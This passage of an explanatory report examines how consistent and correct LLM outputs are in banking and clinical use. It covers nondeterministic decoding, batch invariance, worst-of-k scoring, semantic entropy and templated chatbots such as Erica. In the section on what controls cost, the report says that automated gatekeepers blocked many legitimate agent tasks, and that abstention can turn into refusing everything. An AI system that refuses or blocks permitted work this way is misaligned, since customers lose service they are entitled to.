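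To test whether consistent verdicts were also correct, Khatchadourian wrote 108 banking situations. An explicit rule set the correct verdict for each: allow the action, block it, or send it for review because evidence is missing. Two automated gatekeepers judged every situation three times. One was a general language model that wrote its verdict in a fixed format, and the other was a commercial service that picks a category from a list.

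| Gatekeeper | Modal agreement | Verdicts that matched the rule | Situations with the same wrong verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 93.1% | 82.6% | 9 |
| Category picker | 98.7% | 54.5% | 46 |

A bank that chose the more consistent product would have got the one that was wrong nearly half the time. The category picker also allowed 36 of 108 requests that lacked necessary evidence. For example, without today's date, nobody can tell whether a referral offer with a known expiry date is still open.

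Records can also be consistently incomplete. In a separate test, Khatchadourian took 48 runs with matching records and deleted the first tool call from every record, then all the calls. Agreement stayed at 100% both times. A check for required tools caught only half of the damaged records, because the tools were optional in the other half. Comparing each record with a separate log, which the software wrote as each tool finished, caught every deletion. A bank that relies on stored records to explain a decision needs this comparison, since rerunning the agent won't expose a gap that every run shares.

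### What a control can cost

Helpfulness should be scored separately on the same cases, before and after the control is applied. Answer quality is usually graded against a list of points that a good reply should contain, and the grader can add noise or bias. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to grade six models, including itself. Its judgments agreed with doctors' almost as well as the doctors' agreed with one another (0.601 against 0.625 on an F1 scale, where 1 is perfect), but a model may favour its own answers. Fixed scoring rules avoid both problems, so *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) uses them to score cancer-treatment decisions. Rules work well for figures and triage levels, but much less well for clarity or tone.

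Abstention should be measured by both the share of answerable questions that the system declines, which is the downside for customers, and the share of unanswerable questions that it declines, which is the benefit. The second rate is not enough alone, because a system can score perfectly on it by refusing everything.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) shows that declining to answer when a model is inconsistent prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. Each model answered each multiple-choice question ten times, and an answer counted as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. With the small model Llama 3 8B Instruct at a temperature of 0.3, declining all other questions meant declining about 21 general-knowledge questions in every 100, including 7 for which the model's most common answer was right.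 The system would still give a consistent wrong answer to 22. At a temperature of 1, it would give only 7 wrong answers but decline half the questions, including 21 that a majority vote would have got right. The rule has little effect on larger models because they give few inconsistent answers. Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of questions consistently at 0.3, and 18 in every 100 were consistently wrong.

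Controls on actions can also stop legitimate work. In a simulated bank, Khatchadourian ran 90 customer tasks three times each under three arrangements. With basic checks on the form of each action, the agent completed 121 of the 270 runs. Adding the language-model gatekeeper cut that to 81, and using the category picker instead cut it to 70. Too few runs had unknown outcomes to change this order. Some of the lost runs may have been rightly blocked, but the study has no independent labels to check this. But much of the loss did not come from judgment. Of the 71 runs that ended after three refused proposals under the language-model arrangement, 67 ended solely because the material exceeded a size limit, before the gatekeeper had reviewed it.

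To measure adaptability, a firm can write pairs of cases that differ in one fact that should change the answer, such as whether the patient is pregnant, and count how often the reply changes correctly. It should count harmful errors separately. Wang and colleagues give dangerous cases up to five times the weight of minor ones, but even a weighted average lets many good replies about coughs offset one missed emergency. If a test finds no harmful errors, the firm should also report the upper limit on the harmful error rate, which is about 1% for 300 cases.

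OpenAI reports harm and fit to context separately on HealthBench, its benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. In a 2025 chart, GPT-5's main model made errors in 1.8% of high-stakes situations and failed to adjust to the global health context in 5.3%, compared with 18.5% and 7.1% for the older o1 model. Most of the improvement was in safety, and a single combined score would have hidden this.

### Scoring the worst of several answers

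Worst-of-$k$ scoring combines quality with reliability. A tester collects $n$ answers to the same question, grades each one and works out the average worst grade in a random draw of $k$ answers. With the grades in order from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, the score is

$$W_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1}\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the chance that the $i$th-lowest grade is the worst in the draw. Suppose a clinic collects ten replies to the patient with a swollen tongue. Nine score 0.9, and one scores 0.1 because it leaves out the advice to call 999. The average is 0.82, the expected worst of five is 0.5, and the worst of ten is 0.1. A template that scored 0.7 every time would have a lower average but a much higher worst of ten. The clinic should use the template for a swollen tongue, but the higher average may matter more for a question about when to take the tablets.

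When grades are only right or wrong, the worst-of-$k$ score is the chance that all $k$ answers are right. In the maths-contest tests in *CARM* (2026), a model's score fell from 70% for one answer to 44% for sixteen. If the model had had the same 70% chance of answering each problem correctly, its score for sixteen would have been under 1%. It must therefore have been nearly always right on some problems and unreliable on others, and a firm needs to find the problems where it is unreliable.

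Wang and colleagues used the method on 60 clinical cases with ten answers each, at a temperature of 1. As the number of answers rose from one to ten, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 fell by two-thirds. MedGPT, a medical model, did best but still lost about a third of its score. Several of the researchers work for MedGPT's maker. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may hold up better. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), worst-of-$k$ scores fell for every model and fell most steeply in conversations with several turns, so a clinic that tests only single questions will probably overestimate its assistant.

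HealthBench has a worst-case measure of this kind, and the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores drop by a third on it. The more recent health results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are overall scores, which don't show how bad the worst of several replies would be. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, against 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 64.7 against 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses. OpenAI recommends the Professional version for comparing leading models because it believes the original is close to the point where noise hides real differences.

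Those scores adjust for length, since a longer reply has more chances to mention a point on the grader's list. On HealthBench, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to shorter replies at the same rate. A firm that replaces free text with short templates needs a similar correction, or the templates may score worse partly because they are brief.

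## Deterministic decoding

Deterministic decoding aims to produce exactly the same output every time for the same input. It is the easiest of the four methods to try, because a firm can often switch it on by setting the temperature to zero. This removes randomness from the choice of each token, but the scores the model assigns to possible tokens can still vary slightly between identical requests. Over a long reply, a slight variation is often enough to change the text.

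### Why identical requests can get different text

Computers store numbers with a limited count of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,234, rounds that back to 1,230, and then loses the second 4 the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an American AI company in September 2025, gives a more extreme example from ordinary computer arithmetic:

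$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, 0.1 is too small to change $10^{20}$, so rounding removes it. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers many times for every token. The graphics processor (GPU) doing this work can total a list of 100 numbers in one place, or split it into five groups of 20, total each group and add the five results. Which way is faster depends on how much other work the GPU has. Servers process requests in groups, called batches, to keep the GPU busy, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The GPU may therefore add the numbers for the same mortgage question in a different order at 3 a.m., in a batch of two, than at noon, in a batch of thirty.

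Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which a GPU finishes parallel calculations does not affect the text a language model writes, although it is often given as the reason that answers vary. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result every time, to the last bit, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers. But each customer controls only one request in the set, so a customer who repeats a request can get different answers.

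Most of these shifts don't change which token is chosen, because the most likely token is well ahead of the second. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny change in the scores can put "butter" ahead, and greedy decoding then picks it.

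Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close a model's top two token scores must be for batching to change which token it prefers. They compared a small Qwen2.5 model's preferred next token at 32,640 points in a text, processed first alone and then in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 points (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of points where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

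If the 0.19% rate applied independently to each token, a 100-token reply would have a 17% chance of at least one change, and a 500-token reply would have a 61% chance. One change is usually enough to change the rest of the reply, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again in changing batches. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly at all after the first mismatch.

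Thinking Machines Lab saw the same thing in a much larger model, Qwen3 235B. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the wording differed there but the facts were consistent. A similar split between "costs" and "may cost" in a mortgage reply would matter more, because the two differ in meaning.

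Batch size is the main cause of this variation, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number of GPUs and the GPU version also change the output, especially in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Software faults can add to the variation. Khatchadourian and Franco report that Anthropic traced random anomalies in Claude's output in 2025 to a fault in its sampling software that appeared only at certain batch sizes.

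### Making the arithmetic repeat

The direct solution is batch invariance, where a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines that add up lists so that they always add in the same order. For the longest sums, it split the list into groups of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of groups. A list of 1,000 numbers always becomes three groups of 256 and one of 232, however busy the chip is. With these routines, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical.

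Batch-invariant software is slower than standard software. On one GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training), 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved routine cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard software took, though the lab had not tried hard to make it fast.

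LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Gond and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, found that SGLang processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in this mode on large queued jobs. In a simulated live service at 12 requests a second, the median time to complete a reply rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. The mode slows every request in the batch. When eleven requests were running and only one needed repeatable output, speed fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

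The LLM-42 system adds extra computation only for requests that need deterministic output. The server first generates a stretch of tokens in the normal fast way, in any convenient batch. It then recomputes that stretch in a single pass of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If they don't, it keeps everything up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there. Checking is much faster than generating because the model can process existing tokens all at once.

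In the eleven-request test, LLM-42 kept the speed at 911 tokens a second. Even when every request needed repeatable output, it redid at most 11% of tokens, and it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of the queued workloads. The tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model, so the savings for a large model spread over many GPUs are uncertain. Still, choosing deterministic output request by request suits a regulated firm, since few of its outputs have to match character for character. A bank could turn it on when validators replay a test set and leave it off for everyday chat.

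Using numbers with more digits also reduces changes in output. In another of their tests, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens out of 32,640 with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for running models. They counted 45 with a 16-bit format that keeps more digits and none with 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and computing. The true rate with 32-bit numbers could still be as high as about one in 11,000, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of cases).

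They also tried to train the problem away with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. They added a penalty that applies whenever the top two scores are too close:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\big)$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the two highest scores, $m$ is the gap between them that training aims for, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. The target gap $m$ is twice the size of a shift that batching exceeded only once in a thousand steps, because the highest score could fall by that much while the second-highest rose by the same amount.

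Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same school-level maths problems, this training reduced the number of changed tokens by 35%, from 197 to 128, and the share of answers that came out differently in a batch from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%, and smaller margins lowered it by 1.3 to 2.4 points. The benefit disappeared on other kinds of text, and the largest model trained had only about half a billion parameters. The remaining changes occurred at gaps as wide as before, so the training made changes rarer without ruling them out. A bank that used this method would get fewer correct answers and still not have exact repeatability.

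In their measurements, batching did not change one model's scores on texts of 512 tokens, but with 256 tokens it shifted more than half of the gaps between the top two scores. A firm that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that its system was repeatable, so tests need to use the text lengths and traffic of the real service.

### What a firm can set

Most of these remedies require control of the server. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can choose the temperature, the hardware, the serving software and the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. Even then, Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different result. An auditor who wants to replay an answer two years later would need the original hardware and software as well as the original model.

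A firm that rents a model can use only the decoding settings the provider offers. IBM's watsonx.ai accepted greedy decoding and a fixed seed in Khatchadourian and Franco's 2025 tests. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a seed setting and a code that helps users notice changes to the system behind the model, but OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" results.

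These controls can differ between models from the same provider, and a provider can withdraw them. A model may reject a temperature setting that the provider's interface otherwise accepts. A firm should check the current documentation for the model it plans to use, then run the same request many times to see whether the setting has any effect. The firm's own configuration file is poor evidence that a setting was applied. In Khatchadourian's agent tests, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude requests sent without a temperature setting.

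### Do small models suit compliance?

Khatchadourian and Franco's study of output drift is the best-known evidence on repeatability in finance. They tested five models on three tasks at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, with 16 runs per condition and 480 in total. In the first task, a model answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using passages the software had retrieved. In the other two, it wrote a short client message in a fixed format and turned a request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The table gives the share of runs with identical text.

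| Model | Report answers, 0 | Report answers, 0.2 | SQL, 0 | SQL, 0.2 | Client message, 0 | Client message, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

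Four of the five models wrote the same SQL on every run at a temperature of 0.2, but none reliably repeated its report answers. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. A request such as "Compute total amount across all transactions" has one obvious query, so nearly every token is close to certain and a little randomness rarely changes the output. A list of a bank's main risk factors can begin in many ways, so the same randomness changes it more often.

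The two IBM researchers conclude that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks, and they label the 120-billion-parameter model "non-compliant". They attribute its variation to the architecture of large models. The gap between 16 matching runs and 2 is too wide to be chance, but the study doesn't show that size caused it.

Only one model, GPT-OSS, had 120 billion parameters, and the models were not all served the same way. Qwen ran locally on Ollama, and the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. Even models on the same cloud may run with different batch sizes or numbers of GPUs, both of which change the output. GPT-OSS is also a reasoning model, the kind these differences affect most.

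Thinking Machines Lab's experiment is the strongest evidence against size as the explanation for GPT-OSS's results. Its model had 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS, and produced the same 1,000 tokens in all 1,000 runs once the arithmetic was batch-invariant. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how far token probabilities moved between runs in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and found similar movement in all four. Tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. A model that is surer of its next word, or writes shorter answers, should therefore repeat itself more often. This is a likelier explanation than size, but the paper tested no large models, so it remains only probable for GPT-OSS.

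*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) has the same problem. At a temperature of zero, the number of distinct outputs was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI served, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. Both the model and the serving system changed, so the results can't show which caused the difference. The more useful finding is that rewording the prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%, still at a temperature of zero. At 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

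The number of runs in the IBM study is a smaller problem. By the Wilson interval, 16 matches in 16 runs are compatible with a true match rate as low as 81%. The total of 480 runs is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results. Five models, three tasks, two temperatures and 16 runs per condition account for all 480, but the study also varied the number of simultaneous requests. Its breakdown for Qwen alone lists 18 conditions, which would take 288 runs at 16 each.

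The most serious gap is that Khatchadourian and Franco did not check whether the repeated answers were better; they state that they "measure repeatability, not correctness". They did check SQL totals, but allowed a 5% error, so a quotation of £4,800 for a £5,000 early repayment charge would pass. It makes sense for a lender to choose a small model if it gets the charge right, or for speed or privacy if those matter, but this study gives no reason to think a small model gets the charge right more often.

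### Temperature in clinical tests

Clinical studies do measure correctness, but mostly in older models. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* (Jarrett, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on four difficult emergency cases. The study ran each case 250 times at each of five temperatures, with and without physical examination findings, for 10,000 outputs in total. The model had to name exactly three possible diagnoses, most likely first.

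With the examination findings included, the first diagnosis was correct in every run at a temperature of 0 and in 89.4% of runs at a temperature of 1. Nearly all of the drop came from two cases. Accuracy fell from 100% to 70.4% for cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, and to 88.8% for a form of meningitis. It stayed at 100% for carbon monoxide poisoning. The output still varied at a temperature of 0, where the three-item lists for cholangitis contained six different diagnoses across the 250 runs, but the first diagnosis, which mattered most, was always correct.

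Without the examination findings, GPT-4o made repeatable mistakes at temperature zero. It never listed cholangitis in 250 runs at zero, or at any other temperature. The missing clues were the patient's yellow skin and pain under the right ribs, and the required format did not let the model withhold a diagnosis until someone had examined the patient. For myxedema coma, a severe thyroid failure, the first diagnosis was wrong on every run at zero and right on 9.2% of runs at 1. But the correct diagnosis was among the three listed on every run at zero and on only 82.8% of runs at 1, so a doctor who read all three would still have done better with temperature zero.

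Four cases are too few to say how often either pattern would occur in a real emergency department. The drop in accuracy also depends on the task. In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and five people which of six symptoms, such as vomiting and weight loss, were mentioned in each of 250 veterinary records of cats. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.98 between repeated runs of GPT-4o at a temperature of 0, 0.93 between runs at a temperature of 1, and 0.80 between the people.

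Temperature made no significant difference to accuracy in that study. However, the researchers scored the most common of five answers at each temperature, which would have removed most of the random errors. A clinic that asks only once would not get this benefit. Consistent errors remained. One record mentioned that an owner had found a spat-out pill on the floor. Every run of GPT-4o marked the cat as vomiting, while all five people marked it as not vomiting.

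Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies from 2023 to 2025 on tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Only nine studies repeated their queries, and only three fully reported settings such as temperature. In one study of 362 breast cancer patients, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when the researchers repeated the same query. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was consistent every time. Konzmann and colleagues suggest that consistency varies with the model's architecture, but the two studies also used different patients and questions, and neither figure is a guide to the models a hospital would buy today.

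### What one answer leaves out

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a mortgage reply has four possible openings. One has a probability of 40% and leads to the wrong charge of £4,500. The other three have 20% each and all lead to the correct charge of £5,000. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and quotes £4,500 every time, although the model would reach £5,000 in 60% of sampled replies. A majority vote would be right 68% of the time with five samples and 85% of the time with 25.

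Joshi and colleagues point to large gains from this kind of voting on maths problems, where the model samples several worked solutions and the software keeps the most common final answer. Voting helps only when the greedy answer is wrong more often than the most common one. In the cholangitis case, a vote over five replies at a temperature of 1 would have been right about 84% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a single reply. GPT-4o at a temperature of zero was right 100% of the time, for a fifth of the cost of the vote.

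Disagreement between samples is also a warning of error. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, turns the disagreement into a number. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The software asks the model the same question $K$ times with some randomness, then groups the replies by meaning, putting two replies together if each implies the other. If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the replies, the semantic entropy over $M$ groups is

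$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

If all ten replies to the mortgage question give £5,000 in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If seven give £5,000, two give £4,500 and one gives £500, the entropy is 0.80 using natural logarithms. The maximum is 2.30, when all ten differ. The lender could pass any question with entropy above a chosen threshold to an adviser.

The method detects confabulations, the arbitrary answers that a model makes up when it doesn't know the right one, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). It cannot detect the self-consistent errors that *Too Consistent to Detect* describes, because ten replies of £4,500 have an entropy of 0 even if that figure is wrong. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that sampling noise and unstable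 grouping make the score unreliable, especially when answers vary in length. Its version of the method also rewords the question, which exposes errors that a model repeats for one phrasing but not for another.

The other obstacle is the extra computation. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy always requires several answers. Researchers have trained small programs, called probes, to estimate the uncertainty from the model's internal calculations without generating more answers. A firm that rents its model usually can't use probes because it can't see those calculations.

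Deterministic decoding can be combined with these checks. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) generates one base answer at a temperature of zero and scores its reliability from a separate set of high-temperature samples. A lender could do the same, sending the customer the base answer and using the samples only to decide whether an adviser should see it first. To keep that decision repeatable, the lender would need to fix the samples' seeds and generate them on a batch-invariant server. SGLang can do this with a sampler that, as Gond and colleagues explain, always makes the same draw for the same input and seed.

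Safety testing also needs multiple samples because, as Joshi and colleagues report, rare harmful replies appear only when testers collect many outputs under many variations of a prompt. Testing one greedy output per prompt therefore underestimates the risk. This applies most clearly to a clinic that tests its assistant at temperature zero but runs it at the provider's default temperature, since patients will receive replies that the clinic never tested. A clinic that also runs the assistant at zero faces less risk from random variation, but patients describe their symptoms in many ways, and each wording has its own greedy reply. Its tests should therefore include more rewordings than repeats.

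### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues use these losses to argue against deterministic decoding in general, in a paper subtitled *Why Deterministic Inference Kills*. They argue that a language model assigns different probabilities to a range of possible answers, and that reducing the range to one answer conceals how uncertain the model is. They report that testing with a single greedy output misses failures on reworded instructions, hides abilities that sampling would reveal, weakens reasoning methods that compare several solutions, and understates rare dangers.

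They would rather have firms aim for stable meaning, which they call semantic stability, and a stable spread of answers. Semantic stability is close to what most of a bank's duties require. On this point their argument is stronger than that of Khatchadourian and Franco, who treat any difference in the text as a possible audit failure.

Much of the remaining case against deterministic decoding is about testing, and a firm can test with many samples and phrasings while still giving each customer one repeatable reply. It can also keep reasoning methods that rely on voting, because voting works with fixed seeds. Leaving batching effects in place preserves nothing valuable. They depend on how many other people are using the server, and they give a poor sample of what the model might have written, since all 1,000 runs in the Feynman test agreed on the first 102 tokens.

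The problem that greedy decoding conceals uncertainty is harder to address. A greedy reply looks the same whether the chosen word was 50 percentage points more likely than the next or only a tenth of a point. Where the provider returns token probabilities, the firm can store them with the reply, and Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how easily the text would change. They are less useful for judging whether the reply is true, since a model can assign high probability to a false statement.

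Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes a successful attack reliable, because a prompt that gets a harmful reply once will get it every time. Ordinary mistakes, such as the £4,500 quotation to a customer who overpaid in March, also repeat. But a repeatable error is easier to trace and correct. After the first complaint, the lender could rerun the question, see the same mistake, and use its stored replies to find the other customers who received it.

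## Templated responses

Someone at the firm has read a templated response before any customer receives it. A lawyer can approve the wording of a mortgage answer, and a doctor can approve the advice on a swollen tongue. Deterministic decoding also repeats the same reply, but the first customer receives it before anyone at the firm has read it. A templated system still has to choose which text to send, and this choice matters more than it does with generated text because fixed wording can't compensate for a misread question.

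### Four kinds of template

The simplest template is fixed text that the system sends unchanged, such as the FCA's prescribed risk warning. Every recipient gets the same wording and facts. If the text is wrong or out of date, everyone gets the same mistake, but the firm can correct it for everyone at once. Mistakes are harder to notice when the text is right in general but wrong for the person reading it.

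A template with fields keeps the wording fixed and fills in values looked up for each customer, as in "Repaying in full on [date] costs [amount]". Customers with the same account facts get the same figure as long as ordinary software calculates it. Any errors in the figure then come from the data or the formula. A wrong quotation of £4,500 to a customer who overpaid in March would still fit this sentence, so a review of the wording would not catch it.

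Bank of America's assistant, Erica, guards against errors by showing customers the fields it has filled in. In an example from American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* (January 2026), a customer asks to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch. Erica finds Jorge among the customer's contacts, fills in the amount and the memo, and asks the customer to confirm. This works for details most people can check, such as a payee, but few could check an early repayment charge.

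A firm can also use a model only to select an approved answer. Each answer then keeps its exact wording, but two phrasings of one question can still bring up different answers. Suppose a lender has one approved answer about overpayments, which explains the free 10% allowance, and another about clearing the loan, which states the charge. "Can I pay off some of my mortgage without a charge?" and "Can I pay off my mortgage without a charge?" differ by two words. If the second customer gets the overpayment answer, the lender has misled them, even though the text is accurate and approved.

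The loosest version is a model that rewrites approved text, perhaps to shorten it or simplify the language. The facts should still match the source, but the wording varies, so the text itself can again contain errors. A rewrite might drop the six-month rule on overpayments because it looks like a minor detail. Bank of America is testing a similar approach for staff at its Merrill wealth management arm, whose assistant has about 10,000 prepared answers. On a complicated matter such as a dead customer's account, an adviser may have to read a six-page presentation. The generative model in the test answers the adviser's question from that material, and a person reviews and approves the content.

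### How often the right text arrives

A template system gives the right reply only if a suitable template exists, the system picks it, and the text is correct once the fields are filled. If $c$, $s$ and $t$ are the shares of cases that pass each step, then

$$P(\text{right reply}) = c \times s \times t$$

When templates cover 95% of questions, 97% of those are matched to the right template, and 99.9% of the resulting texts are correct, customers get the right reply 92.1% of the time. Making every text correct would add only about 0.1 percentage points, because most failures come from the 5% of questions that have no template. A system that can pass these questions to a person loses some time and money, while one that must always reply will send the nearest template, however poorly it fits.

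Selection can also take account of harm. Suppose a patient on ramipril writes "my tongue feels too big for my mouth", and the selector puts an 85% probability on the common side effects template and 15% on the emergency one. Picking the likeliest would send advice about coughs. If the clinic judges a missed emergency to be 20 times as bad as a needless instruction to call 999, and $p$ is the probability of an emergency, the expected harm is $20p$ from the side effects template and $1-p$ from the emergency template. The emergency template is better whenever

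$$20p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

At 15%, the clinic should send the 999 advice. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 15 in every 100 messages scored at 15% are emergencies. The clinic has to check this against messages that clinicians have labelled. The factor of 20 is a clinical judgment, and setting it too high would send 999 advice to many people who only have a cough.

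### Scripted assistants in banks

Bank chatbots of the early 2020s show what happens when a system fails to select a suitable templated response. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, examined customers' complaints about them in *Chatbots in consumer finance*. The report found that all ten of the largest American commercial banks used chatbots and that much of the industry relied on simple ones, in which a keyword or menu choice triggered a preset reply. The CFPB has since archived its announcement of the report with a warning that the content may be out of date.

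Some complaints described what the CFPB called "doom loops". A customer asks something outside the chatbot's range and gets a stock reply, then rephrases the question and gets the same reply. One customer whose card payment was due that day couldn't get past the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Another person had received a debt collection notice for money they said they didn't owe. They had no account with the company, but the chat kept telling them to log in, which was probably the right instruction for nearly everyone else who used it.

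The CFPB was also concerned about disputes, which financial firms have legal duties to handle. A chatbot that recognises disputes only from particular words can miss one described in other words, which is especially likely for customers with limited English. Even when the chatbot recognises the dispute, it may just repeat the account record that the customer says is wrong. The bureau made the same criticism of human staff who follow rigid scripts. Complaints can't show how often any of this happened, because people who got their answer had little reason to write to a regulator.

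A stock reply can insult a customer who asked an ordinary question. In January 2025, the fintech commentator David Birch asked Virgin Money's chatbot about merging two ISAs (British tax-free savings accounts). Fortune (2025) reported that the reply began "Please don't use words like that", apparently because the software had taken the word "virgin" for abuse. The bank apologised, and the chatbot is no longer in service. The warning would have suited an abusive customer, so reviewers checking only the wording would have approved it. Testing the chatbot with ordinary questions, many of which would name the bank, would probably have exposed the fault.

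Bank of America has kept using approved answers and has focused on selecting the right one for each question. Its assistant, Erica, handled 200 to 250 types of question, which the bank calls "intents", at its launch in 2018 and now handles more than 700, according to CIO Dive. Software that predates large language models matches the customer's words to an intent, which triggers a rule-based answer or a series of actions.

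Customers start by typing a question about 40% of the time. Erica then shows a list of common questions, and the customer picks the closest. If nothing fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers a member of staff by live chat, phone or appointment. The staff member receives the transcript, and the customer doesn't have to prove their identity again. Customers caught in the loops the CFPB described had no suitable list of questions and no way out.

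The bank's main argument against using a language model here is accuracy. Hari Gopalkrishnan, its chief technology and information officer, told American Banker that the most popular models now avoid made-up statements 98% of the time, but that a 2% error rate is too high for a bank. However, Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reports that "more than 98%" of Erica's users find the information they need, so almost 2% may not. Those failures are usually milder, because a customer who finds nothing can phone the bank, while one who gets a false answer may act on it. The bank does not report how often Erica sends the wrong approved answer, which is the figure to compare with a model's rate of made-up statements.

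The bank's business clients use a separate version, which settles about 43% of enquiries without human help. This figure doesn't measure accuracy either, since an enquiry may count as settled when the client gives up.

Keeping 700 answers accurate takes constant work. The bank had updated Erica more than 75,000 times by August 2025, but *The data has to be perfect* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June that its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, was still talking about the challenge of keeping it precise. Steven Ramirez, a consultant who spoke to American Banker, credits systems like Erica with "almost assured repeatability" but says a rule-based assistant handles unfamiliar situations poorly.

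Where Bank of America uses generative AI in customer service, the model assists an employee, who deals with the customer. In July 2026 the bank added generative features to EricaAssist, which more than 18,000 service staff use during calls. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*, the software summarises why the customer is calling and suggests next steps, and the bank says the software has cut almost a minute from the average call.

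American Banker wrote in January that U.S. banks were not yet offering customers assistants built on large language models. The CFPB had already described Wells Fargo's assistant as using such models to process customers' messages. Both accounts can be right if the model interprets the question and preset software supplies the answer. Either way, the banks' figures don't compare scripted replies with generated ones.

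### The Woebot trial

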